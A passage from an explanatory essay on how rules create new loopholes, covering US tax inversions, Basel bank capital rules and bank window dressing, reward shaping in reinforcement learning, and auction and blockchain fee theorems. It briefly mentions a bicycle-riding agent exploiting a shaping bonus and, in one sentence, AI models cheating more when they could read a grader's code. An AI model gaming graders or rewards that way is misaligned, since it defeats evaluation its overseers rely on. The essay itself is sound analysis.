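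Some of the cancellations had causes other than the Treasury's rules. Pfizer and the British company AstraZeneca failed to agree on a deal, and in August, before the announcement, Walgreens gave up its plan after public criticism. Companies also proposed at least 14 new inversions between the announcement and January 2017.

In November 2015, the US Treasury made it harder for merging companies to put their new parent in a third country with lower taxes. The rule applied only if the US company's shareholders would own between 60% and 80% of the new parent. Some later mergers split ownership about equally, including one in which a US oil-services company and France's Technip planned to put their new parent in Britain. The ownership test gave companies a reason to keep the US share below 60%, much as the window tax gave households a reason to stop at nine windows. But companies can also have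 ordinary business reasons to merge as equals, so these mergers are weaker evidence of avoidance than the window counts.

Also in November 2015, Pfizer announced a merger with Allergan, an Irish company, that would have left Pfizer's shareholders with 56% of the combined company. Allergan was large enough for this partly because it had absorbed several American companies. Under the ownership test, each acquisition makes a foreign company a more useful partner for the next, larger US company. In April 2016, the Treasury decided to ignore stock that a foreign company had issued to acquire US companies in the previous three years. Americans for Tax Fairness, a campaign group, calculated that this would raise Pfizer shareholders' stake, as measured by the test, to about 70%. Pfizer withdrew from the merger two days after the Treasury's announcement.

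The test also created this advantage, since without the test, how Allergan had grown would not have affected Pfizer's tax residence. However, the earlier acquisitions may have had other purposes, so the episode does not show that anyone built Allergan to get around the test.

### The 2017 tax reform

In December 2017, Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, which made having a foreign parent company less valuable. It also replaced the tax on bringing foreign profits home with an annual minimum tax on some of those profits, and added penalties for companies that inverted within the next ten years. CFO Brew's *In 2013 the Treasury took a bold step to crack down on corporate tax inversions* (2025) calls the rate cut the "real nail in the coffin" for inversions.

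The Congressional Research Service gives more credit to the 2016 regulations. Foreign purchases of Irish-linked US businesses had already fallen from $176 billion in 2015 to $35 billion in 2016 and $7 billion in 2017. But Pfizer's chief executive said deals were generally on hold while Congress considered tax reform, so companies may have been responding to the expected rate cut. The figures cannot separate these explanations.

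The reform may also have created a loophole of its own. The new minimum tax exempted a 10% return on tangible assets abroad, such as factories and equipment, so a company with $100 of these assets could exclude $10 of foreign profits from the tax. This gave companies a reason to own more of these assets abroad.

### Judging purpose and substance

Lawmakers could try to end this sequence of loopholes and patches with a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets tax officials and courts disregard an arrangement that complies with the wording of the law but exists mainly to avoid tax. Officials and courts judge the arrangement by its purpose and economic substance, so lawmakers don't have to describe every scheme in advance.

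In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), the legal scholar David Weisbach argued for using broad standards alongside precise rules. In most areas of law, a rule that gives the wrong result in a rare case does little harm, but in tax law people look for such cases and make them common. If the law relies only on precise rules, lawmakers have to cover every such case, and the rules become increasingly complicated. A broad standard lets courts deal with strange arrangements afterwards, so the rules can stay simple.

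The drawback is that taxpayers can't be sure how a court will judge an arrangement. Weisbach considers this less of a problem than it may seem, because tax shelters produce nothing of value to society, so society loses little if uncertainty discourages them. This argument is strong for arrangements that have no use besides saving tax, but weaker for mergers, which may have both tax and business purposes. When the US manufacturer Eaton merged with Cooper, an Irish company, it expected to save $535 million in 2016, of which $165 million would come from lower taxes. A court would have to decide whether the tax saving was enough to make the merger an attempt to avoid tax.

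Precise rules can be uncertain too. Parliament never clearly defined a window for the window tax, and in 1848 a Cambridge professor was paying the tax on a hole in the wall of his coal cellar.

The inversion law provides some evidence on how well a purpose test works. Since 2004, it has required officials to disregard transfers if "a principal purpose" is to avoid the ownership test. This is narrower than a general anti-avoidance rule, but it covers manoeuvres like the cash and dividend tricks. The Treasury still had to write specific rules against those tricks. In 2016, it also chose a fixed 36-month period for its rule on earlier acquisitions, rather than making the rule depend on whether there was a "demonstrable plan". This is easier to apply, but it catches companies that had no plan to avoid tax and misses those that wait long enough.

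This evidence is limited because nobody knows how many companies the purpose test deterred. A general rule that takes effect for every taxpayer at once is also hard to study, because it leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

The reaction to the 2016 rule shows why companies value advance notice. An article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance criticized the rule for applying even when companies had already signed binding merger agreements. In a court filing published by Tax Notes, opponents argued that the Treasury had exceeded its powers and designed the rule to destroy a single deal. A federal court set the rule aside in 2017 because the Treasury had not invited comments first, but the Treasury issued a final version the following year.

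A purpose test can also create a second-order loophole. Once a company's tax bill depends on its reasons for a transaction, the company can lower the bill by producing evidence of a good reason, such as a consultant's report on the business benefits of a merger. Officials then have to judge whether the evidence is genuine, much as the employer had to check that the inspector was reliable.

### Removing the difference in treatment

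Another way to end the sequence is to remove the tax difference that makes avoidance worthwhile. The 2017 rate cut partly did this. The global minimum tax, which more than 130 countries agreed on in 2021, is a more ambitious attempt. It sets a minimum rate of 15% on the profits of multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million.

Suppose the minimum tax rate is 15% and a multinational group earns 100 in a country that taxes profits at 5%. That country can collect the missing 10 itself. If it doesn't, the country where the group's parent is based can collect it, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can. Moving profits to the low-tax country therefore doesn't reduce the tax on them below 15%, and neither does moving the parent. A group can still gain by moving profits from a country that taxes them at 25% to one that taxes them at 15%.

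Under one exception, the minimum tax excludes profit equal to a percentage of a group's payroll and tangible assets in each country. This percentage will fall to 5% by 2033. If the group in the example has payroll and tangible assets worth 500 in the low-tax country, the exclusion will eventually be 25. The extra tax will then be 10% of 75, or 7.5 instead of 10. The exclusion is meant to spare real business activity, but it also lets a group shelter more profit by moving staff and factories to low-tax countries. Because the exclusion itself creates this benefit, it may be a second-order loophole, depending on whether the countries that agreed to it consider the result unwanted.

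The treatment of tax credits gives governments a similar opportunity. Suppose a company earns 100 and owes 20 in tax, and its government wants to give it 10 in support. With an ordinary tax credit, the company's tax falls to 10% of its profit, and it owes another 5 under the minimum tax. If the government instead offers a credit that it will pay in cash when the company owes too little tax to use it, the 10 counts as income. The company's tax rate is then 20/110, or about 18%, and it owes nothing extra. Governments that want to attract companies therefore have a reason to redesign their tax breaks. This is a second-order loophole, because without the minimum tax the two kinds of credit would be worth the same to this company.

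In January 2026, the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with US parents from the two parts of the system that let other countries collect the missing tax. These groups still owe any minimum tax that a low-tax country charges on profits earned there, and the US has its own minimum taxes. The agreement also allowed more tax breaks linked to spending or production. The exemption could make having a US parent an advantage for some groups, which would reverse the incentive behind inversions.

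The €750 million revenue threshold is another notch. A group just below it owes no minimum tax and so may have a reason to limit its reported revenue, just as households limited their windows.

### Loopholes that lawmakers leave open

In these histories, a loophole may survive because lawmakers could not find a way to close it or because they chose not to. The Treasury said in 2014 that only legislation could fully stop inversions, so it was writing patches partly because Congress had not acted. Later bills would have treated a company as American if its former US shareholders owned more than 50% of it, or if its managers stayed in the US. Companies could still have tried to stay under the ownership threshold, but doing so would not have helped any company still run from the US.

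Lobbying can also change a patch after officials announce it. In April 2016, the Treasury proposed limits on lending between a foreign parent and its US business. The Treasury Department (2016) said in a fact sheet that companies would have to document that each loan was really a loan or lose the tax treatment of debt. After companies commented, the final version exempted many short-term loans and dropped a power to treat a single loan as part debt and part equity. The documentation requirement was then delayed for a year.

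Lawmakers may also disagree about whether avoidance does enough harm to justify stopping it. The Congressional Budget Office projected that inversions and profit shifting together would reduce corporate tax revenue by about 2.5% in 2027. In a preliminary paper, Gunn and Lys (2016) argued that inversions were likely to increase US tax collections. One possible reason is that shareholders often have to pay capital gains tax when their company inverts, and estimates of corporate tax don't include that revenue.

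The clusters of houses with 7, 9, 14 and 19 windows are good evidence that households responded to the window tax. The tax lasted for more than 150 years even though its harm was visible from the street, but Oates and Schwab suggest that governments kept it partly because they needed money for wars. Its survival is therefore poor evidence that nobody could have designed a better tax.

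## Case histories and natural experiments in bank capital rules

Bank supervisors collect records of individual loans and daily borrowing, so researchers can measure how banks respond to a rule more directly than they can measure tax avoidance, which they often have to infer from outward signs such as the number of windows in a house. Since 1988, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards, has issued three main versions of its rules on bank capital, known as Basel I, II and III.

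### What a capital rule does

A bank's capital is the funding it gets from its shareholders, who bear losses first. Suppose a bank has lent 100, using 92 from depositors and other lenders and 8 of capital.

| | At the start | After losing 5 | After losing 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Deposits and other debt | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Capital | 8 | 3 | −2 |

A bank that loses more than its capital can't repay everyone. Governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue banks to prevent panics, which gives depositors less reason to worry about what a bank does with their money. Banks can then take more risk, with less capital, than is good for everyone else. Capital rules set a minimum level of capital to counter this.

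Basel I sorted assets into broad classes, gave each class a risk weight between 0 and 100%, and required banks to hold capital equal to 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Company loans had a weight of 100%, so a $100 loan required $8 of capital whether the borrower was a stable utility or a struggling start-up.

Suppose a bank has 8 units of capital. Without a capital rule, its lenders would insist on capital of 2% against safe company loans and 8% against risky ones. Safe loans earn 1% after costs, and risky ones earn 3%.

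| | Safe loans the bank can make | Profit from them | Risky loans the bank can make | Profit from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 400 | 4 | 100 | 3 |
| Same 8% for both | 100 | 1 | 100 | 3 |

In this example, the rule creates a second-order loophole because it makes the risky loans the better choice. If the bank's lenders never asked about risk, the bank would have preferred the risky loans even without the rule.

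### Kane's regulatory dialectic

The economist Edward Kane spent decades developing a theory of how banks and regulators respond to each other. In *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking* (2012), he calls it the regulatory dialectic, after Hegel's account of change through conflict. Regulators impose a rule, banks find ways around it and lobby to soften it, and regulators write a new rule, which starts the next round. Kane compares banks to children who obey the letter of their parents' rules and ignore the spirit. Parents can punish this as disobedience, but bank regulators rarely can unless they have something like the general anti-avoidance rules in tax law.

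Kane argues that this game has "no stationary equilibrium", meaning that regulators will never find a rule that banks stop trying to avoid. Regulators move more slowly than banks, so they are always behind. They can reduce the damage from crises but can't eliminate them. In *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, Kane (1981) adds that the gap in speed widens when technology and markets change faster.

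The prediction about speed is testable, but the prediction that avoidance never ends is harder to test because a period without new avoidance could always be a pause. The theory also doesn't predict whether each new loophole will be larger or smaller than the last.

### Basel I: moving loans off the balance sheet

Regulatory arbitrage means rearranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies while its substance stays the same. In *The Dialectics of Bank Capital*, Gerding (2017) distinguishes the capital the rules require from the effective capital banks have after such rearrangements.

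Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) studied a large example in *Securitization without risk transfer*. A bank would set up a separate vehicle, called a conduit, to buy loans and securities that typically lasted three to five years. The conduit paid for them by selling investors short-term debt, usually due within 30 days, and kept replacing it with new debt. The bank guaranteed repayment to reassure investors.

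The capital requirement depended on the type of guarantee. A credit guarantee, which covered investors whatever happened to the assets, required as much capital as holding the assets directly. A liquidity guarantee was supposed to cover only a temporary shortage of cash. It required no capital until a US rule in 2004 set the requirement at a tenth of the usual amount. The liquidity guarantee lapsed if the assets defaulted, but banks defined default so that the debt held by investors would almost always fall due first. Under the 2004 rule, a bank could therefore back $100 of company loans with $0.80 of capital instead of $8 and still bear nearly all the risk.

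At the start of 2007, there were 301 conduits with $1.24 trillion of debt, 61% of which was covered by liquidity guarantees. Acharya and colleagues compared 126 large American and European banks between 2000 and 2006. They measured each bank's equity as a share of its total assets, because conduits inflate this ratio less than the official risk-weighted one. When the ratio rose by one standard deviation, the bank's use of conduits with liquidity guarantees fell by about 40% of the average. The use of conduits with credit guarantees, which saved no capital, showed no such pattern. This makes it less likely that thinly capitalised banks used conduits simply because they were a good investment.

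The timing also fits. Growth stalled in late 2001, when US accounting standard-setters began to review such vehicles after Enron collapsed. After US regulators confirmed the light capital treatment in July 2004, commercial banks' conduit debt with liquidity guarantees grew from $500 billion that September to $900 billion in July 2007. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for assets in conduits as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

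The accounting review led standard-setters to add a patch in 2003, telling banks to put conduits back on their balance sheets, where they would count towards a separate US limit on total borrowing. But a bank could keep a conduit off its balance sheet by selling an outside investor notes that absorbed the conduit's expected loss. Expected losses were tiny, so these notes covered only about 0.1% of conduit assets, and the bank kept the risk of a severe loss. The first version of the accounting rule came out in January 2003, and Bank of America's largest conduit had sold such notes by October, which is consistent with Kane's prediction about speed.

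Banks already wanted to lend with little capital before Basel I, so moving loans into conduits was displacement. But they would have had no reason without the rules to write guarantees that lapsed just too late for the lapse to matter, or to sell a thousandth of the assets as expected loss, so those were second-order loopholes.

In August 2007, investors lost confidence in the conduits and stopped renewing their loans. Only 2.5% of the debt outstanding that July had defaulted by the end of 2008, because the banks repaid most investors. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming the assets lost 5 to 15% of their value.

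### Basel II: letting banks estimate the risk

Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, was partly meant to fix the problem of broad risk classes. Large banks could use their own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default, and a higher estimate raised the capital requirement. This reduced the reward for choosing the riskiest company loans but gave banks a reason to underestimate risk.

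*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested this with records of German business loans from 2008 to 2012. Of 1,603 banks, 45 used their own models. Supervisors approved these models one group of loans at a time, so for several years each bank had some loans whose estimates determined its capital and others whose estimates did not. The researchers looked for companies that had borrowed from two of these banks, with one loan in each category. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default within a year.

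The estimates were 22 to 29% lower when they determined capital. For a typical loan, this lowered the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%. The full samples show the same pattern:

| | Estimates determined capital | Estimates did not determine capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, range across years | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

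The recession can't explain this, because estimates for the other loans were about right or slightly too high in the same years. The interest rates suggest that the banks knew which loans were riskier. The errors were also larger where banks gained more from underestimating risk. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates for the same company in the same year. Under the formula, a small reduction in the estimate lowers required capital most when the estimate is already low. For the loans that banks rated safest, the average estimate was 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have required another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%.

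Banks do not seem to have lowered their estimates for existing loans, a change supervisors might have noticed. The errors were concentrated in new loans, possibly because banks ignored bad impressions that outsiders could not easily check, such as doubts about a company's managers. Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. They also consider whether banks got approval first for the models that happened to be optimistic, but this would not explain why the errors were larger in loans made after the reform.

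This is unusually direct evidence of a second-order loophole, because the comparison loans show what banks reported when they had nothing to gain from a low estimate. Each bank was in effect inspecting itself, and the supervisors who approved its models then had to check those inspections.

Basel II also narrowed the older loophole. Its standard method raised the capital requirement for liquidity guarantees to 20% of the normal amount. But when the crisis began, some European banks had not yet adopted Basel II, and US banks were still using Basel I.

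### Basel III: shrinking for the reporting date

Kane cites research showing that risk-weighted capital did not help predict which banks would need rescuing in the crisis. Basel III kept the risk weights but added a leverage limit, which requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposure, however safe its assets are. A bank can't get around this limit by underestimating risk, but it can reduce its exposure on the days when it reports.

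An easy way to do so is to cut back on repos. In a repo, a bank sells securities for cash and agrees to buy them back, often the next day. The deal works like a short-term loan, and the cash adds to the bank's assets. If a bank with 4 of capital and 100 of assets borrows another 20 this way, its leverage ratio falls from 4% to 3.3%, while its risk-weighted ratio stays the same because cash has a risk weight of zero. The bank can report 4% if it lets its repos end just before the reporting date.

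Bassi, Behn and colleagues, in *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, examined daily repo records for 36 large euro-area banks from September 2016 to June 2021. The banks reduced their repos by about 12.5%, or €66 billion, before quarter-ends and by up to 25%, or €132 billion, before year-ends. Regulators also use year-end figures to set an extra capital requirement, or surcharge, for global systemically important banks, whose failure could endanger the whole financial system.

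The timing of the reductions matched the length of the contracts. Two-week repos began to fall ten or eleven trading days before the reporting date, one-week repos five or six days before, and overnight repos only in the last two days. Banks with leverage ratios in the lower half of the sample cut their repos by €1.7 billion more per bank at quarter-ends than the others, but risk-weighted ratios made no difference. Interest rates on repos fell at the same time, which suggests that banks wanted to borrow less, not that lenders had withdrawn.

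In *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, a Basel Committee working paper, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) found causal evidence that the surcharge leads banks to shrink at year-end. But the Committee's research attributes only about half of the year-end contractions to the surcharge, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*. That half is a second-order loophole, since without the surcharge a bank would gain nothing by turning away profitable business for a few days.

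### Floors, averages and overlapping limits

In 2017, the Basel Committee agreed on a floor for banks that use their own models. Their risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. The table shows how much capital a bank needs for 100 of assets under each rule. The bank has to satisfy every rule, so it needs the highest of these amounts.

| Assets | Bank's own model | Floor | Leverage limit | Capital needed |
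|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company loans, accurate weight of 100% | 8 | 5.8 | 3 | 8 |
| The same loans, weight understated as 50% | 4 | 5.8 | 3 | 5.8 |
| The same loans, weight understated as 30% | 2.4 | 5.8 | 3 | 5.8 |
| Government bonds, weight of 0% | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Without the floor and the leverage limit, halving the weight would save the bank 4. With them, it saves 2.2, and understating the risk any further saves nothing. The floor shrinks this loophole but does not close it. A bank that has reached the floor also faces the old Basel I incentive, because its capital requirement depends only on the class of asset.

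Each rule partly makes up for weaknesses in the others. Government bonds had a risk weight of zero when several eurozone governments ran into trouble in 2009 and 2010, so only a measure based on total assets, such as the leverage ratio, counted banks' holdings of them. A leverage limit alone would require the same capital for those bonds as for a loan to a start-up, which would also reward risk, but the risk weights counteract this. A manoeuvre that helps a bank meet one limit may therefore not help it meet another.

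Some manoeuvres help banks meet all of the ratios. Capital is the numerator of every ratio, and Kane points out that banks have leeway in how soon they recognise losses on loans. Delaying recognition of a loss raises a bank's apparent capital by the same amount under every rule. Business can also move to firms that the rules do not cover. Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) notes that nonbanks have long dominated the US mortgage market, and that regulators now want to ease a capital rule that discourages banks from competing there.

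The remedy for loopholes created by reporting dates is to use averages. Suppose a bank has assets of 120 for the first 85 days of a quarter and 100 for the last five. It reports 100 under a quarter-end rule and about 119 under a daily average. To report a daily average of 100, it would have to be smaller for most of the quarter, which is what the rule is meant to achieve. An average of three month-end figures would be weaker, because the bank could shrink briefly at each month-end. Bassi and colleagues recommend averages for the leverage ratio and suggest considering them for the surcharge.

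### The rules in 2026

By October 2025, the floor and the revised credit risk rules were in effect in about 80% of the Basel Committee's 27 member jurisdictions.

US regulators published a different plan in March 2026, which the Federal Reserve's *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (2026) divides into three parts. One part, the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), would stop large banks from using their own models for credit risk, which would remove the loophole that Behn and colleagues measured. The plan also rejects the international floor, according to Jones Day. The floor would matter less without credit risk models, but banks could still use models for market risk, the risk of losses from trading.

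The plan would also change the surcharge for systemically important banks. The Federal Reserve (2026) would replace some single-date figures with averages and make the jumps between surcharge levels smaller. Jones Day reports steps of 0.1 percentage points. Smaller steps weaken a bank's incentive to stay just below a threshold, as a window tax without notches would have done for homeowners.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected a vote on the final Basel rules that month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). A plan with fewer loopholes is not necessarily stricter. The March proposals would reduce the capital banks need, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*.

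Large US banks also face stress tests, which estimate how much capital they would lose in an imagined recession. On 30 September, the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted changes to make the tests more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed will average results over two years and seek public comment every year on its models and scenarios. With averaging, a bank gains less from a single good result. But banks that know the models in advance could choose assets whose risks the models underestimate, much as AI models cheated more successfully when they could read the grader's code.

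### Loopholes that shrink and loopholes that persist

Even if Kane is right that avoidance never ends, patched rules can still make banks safer. *G-SIB denominators and scores dynamics* (2024), a Basel Committee working paper, found that over ten years systemically important banks had changed their balance sheets broadly as the surcharge was meant to encourage. Some of that change may be window dressing, since banks report many of the figures at year-end. The Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026) found that large banks' risk-based and leverage ratios were stable in mid-2025, but this is weaker evidence because banks have learned to manage the ratios they report.

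The absence of Spanish and Portuguese conduits is better evidence that a well-designed rule can close a particular route. But it comes from only two countries and doesn't show that their banks were safer overall.

Whether patching is worthwhile depends largely on whether each new loophole is smaller than the last. Suppose a loophole saves banks 8 a year, and exploiting any loophole costs them 0.5. If each patch halves the saving, it falls to 4, 2, 1 and then 0.5. After four patches banks have nothing to gain, and the regress ends. If each patch instead leads to a new loophole worth 8, the regress continues and the public is no better protected.

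The three studies offer some support for the idea that successive loopholes get smaller. A liquidity guarantee cut the capital required for an asset by at least 90%, all year round. Favourable estimates cut it by 12.5 to 17.5% relative to similar loans. Reducing balance sheets for the reporting date affected one part of them, usually for less than two weeks. But the studies measure different things in different groups of banks, and the loopholes overlapped in time. The €34.7 billion shortfall also shows that a modest percentage cut can matter when it applies to a very large number of loans.

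Each of these loopholes persisted while the rule behind it stayed the same. German banks underestimated defaults in every year from 2008 to 2012, and euro-area banks cut their repos at every quarter-end in the sample. The Basel Committee agreed on the floor about ten years after Basel II took effect, and set 2023 as the date for countries to introduce it. By contrast, the conduits' debt that carried liquidity guarantees nearly doubled in less than three years.

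## Theorems on corrections that add no new incentive

In settings simpler than bank regulation, a designer can sometimes prove in advance that a correction adds no new incentive of a particular kind. Other theorems show that corrections of a certain type cannot work.

### A bonus that cancels out

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. A program rewarded only on arrival may take a very long time to learn, so they also rewarded it for riding towards the goal. They did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. This is a second-order loophole, because riding in circles would have earned nothing without the added reward.

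*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a simpler version. A bicycle must move along a row of four positions to reach a goal. Each move earns −1, except the last, which earns 100. The designer then adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal except the last. Those moves now earn 2 and a move back still earns −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it rolls forward and back. If distant rewards count as much as immediate ones, rolling back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal.

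Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a type of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer assigns every state of the world a fixed number, Φ, known as its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, its bonus is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor. An agent with a γ of 0.9 values a reward 10% less for each step it has to wait. Suppose such an agent moves around a loop of three positions, A, B and C, with potentials of 0, 10 and 20.

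| Move | Bonus | Discount | Discounted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 1 | 9 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 | 0.9 | 7.2 |
| C to A | 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20 | 0.81 | −16.2 |
| Whole loop | | | 0 |

Over any journey of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state), because the potentials in between cancel out. As T grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, leaving −Φ(first state), which is the same whatever the agent does next. The bonus therefore changes the total value of every plan by the same amount, so the best plan stays the best. Klassen points out that a plan that is nearly the best with the bonus is therefore also nearly the best without it.

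Small departures from the formula can bring the loophole back. If the designer leaves out γ and rewards the agent with the difference in potential, the three bonuses are 10, 10 and −20. After discounting, they add up to 10 + 9 − 16.2 = 2.8, so the agent again gains by going in circles. If a task has an end point, the potential there has to be zero. Otherwise, an agent that could end the task at C would keep the 16.2 it had collected on the way, which might lead it to stop there.

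Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change other than a potential-based bonus or a rescaling of the whole reward can make a worse policy look best. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain why the potential-based bonus is harmless. For several common learning algorithms, adding the bonus has the same effect as starting the agent with different guesses about how valuable each state is. Further experience can correct those guesses.

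The theorem does not help if the baseline objective is wrong. If an agent's reward function wrongly favours rocks over diamonds, giving diamonds a high potential might lead the agent to explore near them sooner, but its best policy would still be to gather rocks. The bonus is safe because it never changes the best policy, but removing an unwanted incentive usually requires changing that policy.

### Truthful bids and false names

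Economists have proved results about rules that do change behaviour. If the winners of an auction pay what they bid, bidders have a reason to bid less than an item is worth to them. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction removes this reason. Bidders state how much they value each combination of items, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total stated value. Each winner pays the amount by which their presence reduces the value everyone else gets. A bid affects what the bidder wins but not the price of winning it, so nobody can gain by misstating their values.

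This proof assumes that each person submits one bid. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, point out that on the internet anyone can bid under several e-mail addresses. Suppose a bidder values two items at 6 each, and a rival values the pair at 8 but either item alone at 0.

| Bids | Payment | Bidder's gain |
|---|---|---|
| One name bids 6 for each item and 12 for the pair | 8 | 4 |
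| Two names bid 6, each for a different item | 2 + 2 = 4 | 8 |
| Two names bid 8, each for a different item | 0 + 0 = 0 | 12 |

A bidder using one name deprives the rival of a pair worth 8 and so pays 8. If the bidder instead uses two names and bids 6 under each, the auctioneer calculates that without the first name, the rival would have won and the others would have got 8. With it, they get 6, the stated value of the item that goes to the second name. The bidder pays the difference of 2 under the first name and, by the same calculation, 2 under the second. If the bidder bids 8 under each name, neither name seems to reduce what the others get, so the bidder takes both items for nothing.

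This is a second-order loophole. If winners paid their own bids, splitting a bid of 9 for the pair into two bids of 4.5 would save nothing.

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no redesign can remove the problem if the auction must always give the items to whoever values them most. Their argument works with the same numbers:

1. Suppose two separate people each want a different item and value it at 6, while the rival values the pair at 8. Both people should win. Either of them would still win with a value just above 2, and someone with that value would refuse to pay more than it. The auction therefore can't charge either person more than about 2, or they would pretend to have the lower value.
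2. A single bidder who values both items at 6 each can pose as these two people. The auction therefore can't charge this bidder more than about 4 for the pair.
3. A bidder who values the items at 3 each should lose to the rival. But by claiming to value them at 6 each, this bidder can get both for about 4 and gain 2.

An auction that removes the gain from false names therefore gives some bidders a reason to lie about their values.

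The bidder gains from using false names because the rival wants the items only as a pair. If the rival valued either item alone at 4, each false name would pay 4 and the bidder would gain nothing by using two. Yokoo and colleagues proved that the VCG auction is safe from false names if an extra bidder always adds less value when more people are already bidding. The allowed bids must also fit this pattern.

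Even then, the proof covers only one person bidding under several names, and separate people can still collude. In one of Yokoo and colleagues' examples, two honest bidders each win an item and pay 8. If each claims to have no use for the item the other wants most, both pay nothing.

### Auctioneers who may cheat

With only one item, the VCG auction becomes a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. This gives the auctioneer a reason to lie. If the two highest bids are 100 and 60, the auctioneer can claim that the second was 99, and the winner can't tell. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, quote a Connecticut auctioneer who charged a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, the auctioneer would gain nothing by inventing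 a second bid.

Akbarpour and Li assume that the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately and will cheat whenever that is profitable, as long as everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. They call an auction credible if the auctioneer still does best by following the rules. They then compare auctions that maximise the seller's expected revenue, assuming that only winners pay and that bidders' values are drawn independently from the same probability distribution.

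| Auction | Does each bidder act only once? | Is honest bidding always best? | Is it credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

They proved that no auction of this kind has all three properties. An ascending auction, in which the price rises until one bidder remains, is credible because an auctioneer who invents a rival to push up the price may drive the real bidder away. If the seller has set the best minimum price, this risk outweighs the possible gain. Bidders could also solve the problem by announcing their bids publicly at the same time, but many prefer to keep them private.

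A small change in the assumptions can undo the result. According to *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025), even the best first-price auction is no longer credible if the seller has private information about the item's cost. The ascending auction can still achieve the best outcome in the paper's model.

### Fees for space on a blockchain

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, and its users pay fees for space in each new block. The miner who assembles a block acts as the auctioneer, but can also insert fake bids and make private deals with users. Chung and Shi (2021), in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, define three conditions for a fee system:

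- **User incentive compatibility:** each user does best by bidding honestly, if the miner follows the rules.
- **Miner incentive compatibility:** the miner does best by following the rules, whatever the users bid.
- **Side-contract-proofness:** a miner and a small group of users can't increase their combined gain by colluding.

They proved that a system that meets the user and side-contract conditions can never pay the miner anything, even if the miner can collude with only one user. *What Can Cryptography Do For Decentralized Mechanism Design* (2022) notes that this is true for any block size. If block space is limited, no useful system meets both conditions.

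Miners can't keep the fees because they could secretly refund part of them to users. Suppose space in the block costs 5 and a user values it at 3, so the user should stay out. If the miner refunds 4, the user pays 1 for something worth 3, and the miner earns 1 from space that might have gone unused. If the system destroys the fee, the deal no longer works because the two of them would together lose 5 to gain 3.

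*Transaction Fee Mining and Mechanism Design* (2023) outlines the general proof. The user condition determines how a user's payment must change when their bid changes. The side-contract condition requires the payment minus the miner's revenue to change in the same way, since the miner and the user care only about their combined loss. Both conditions can hold only if the user's bid has no effect on the miner's revenue. Lowering every bid to zero, one at a time, therefore leaves the revenue unchanged, and since a miner earns nothing when all users bid zero, the revenue must always be zero.

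Destroying the fee isn't enough when space is limited. Suppose a block has room for one transaction, the fee of 5 is destroyed, and two users value the space at 6 and 9:

- If the system picks a user at random, the one who values the space at 9 can pay the miner privately for a guaranteed place.
- If the highest bid wins and the fee stays at 5, the other user has a reason to bid more than 9.
- If the fee rises to match the losing bid of 6, the winner and the miner can save 1 by leaving that bid out.

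Each repair creates a reason for a different kind of cheating, and the theorem shows that no cleverer rule avoids this.

Cryptography may help by removing some options. For example, several miners can jointly calculate the result from encrypted bids, so that none of them can secretly drop a bid. Such a system's safety still depends on which kinds of cheating its designers consider. *Maximizing Miner Revenue in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2023) lets each user submit several bids or none, which accounts for bids under false names. *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2024) compares definitions of collusion, including one in which the miner colludes with every user at once.

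### Testing the monitor

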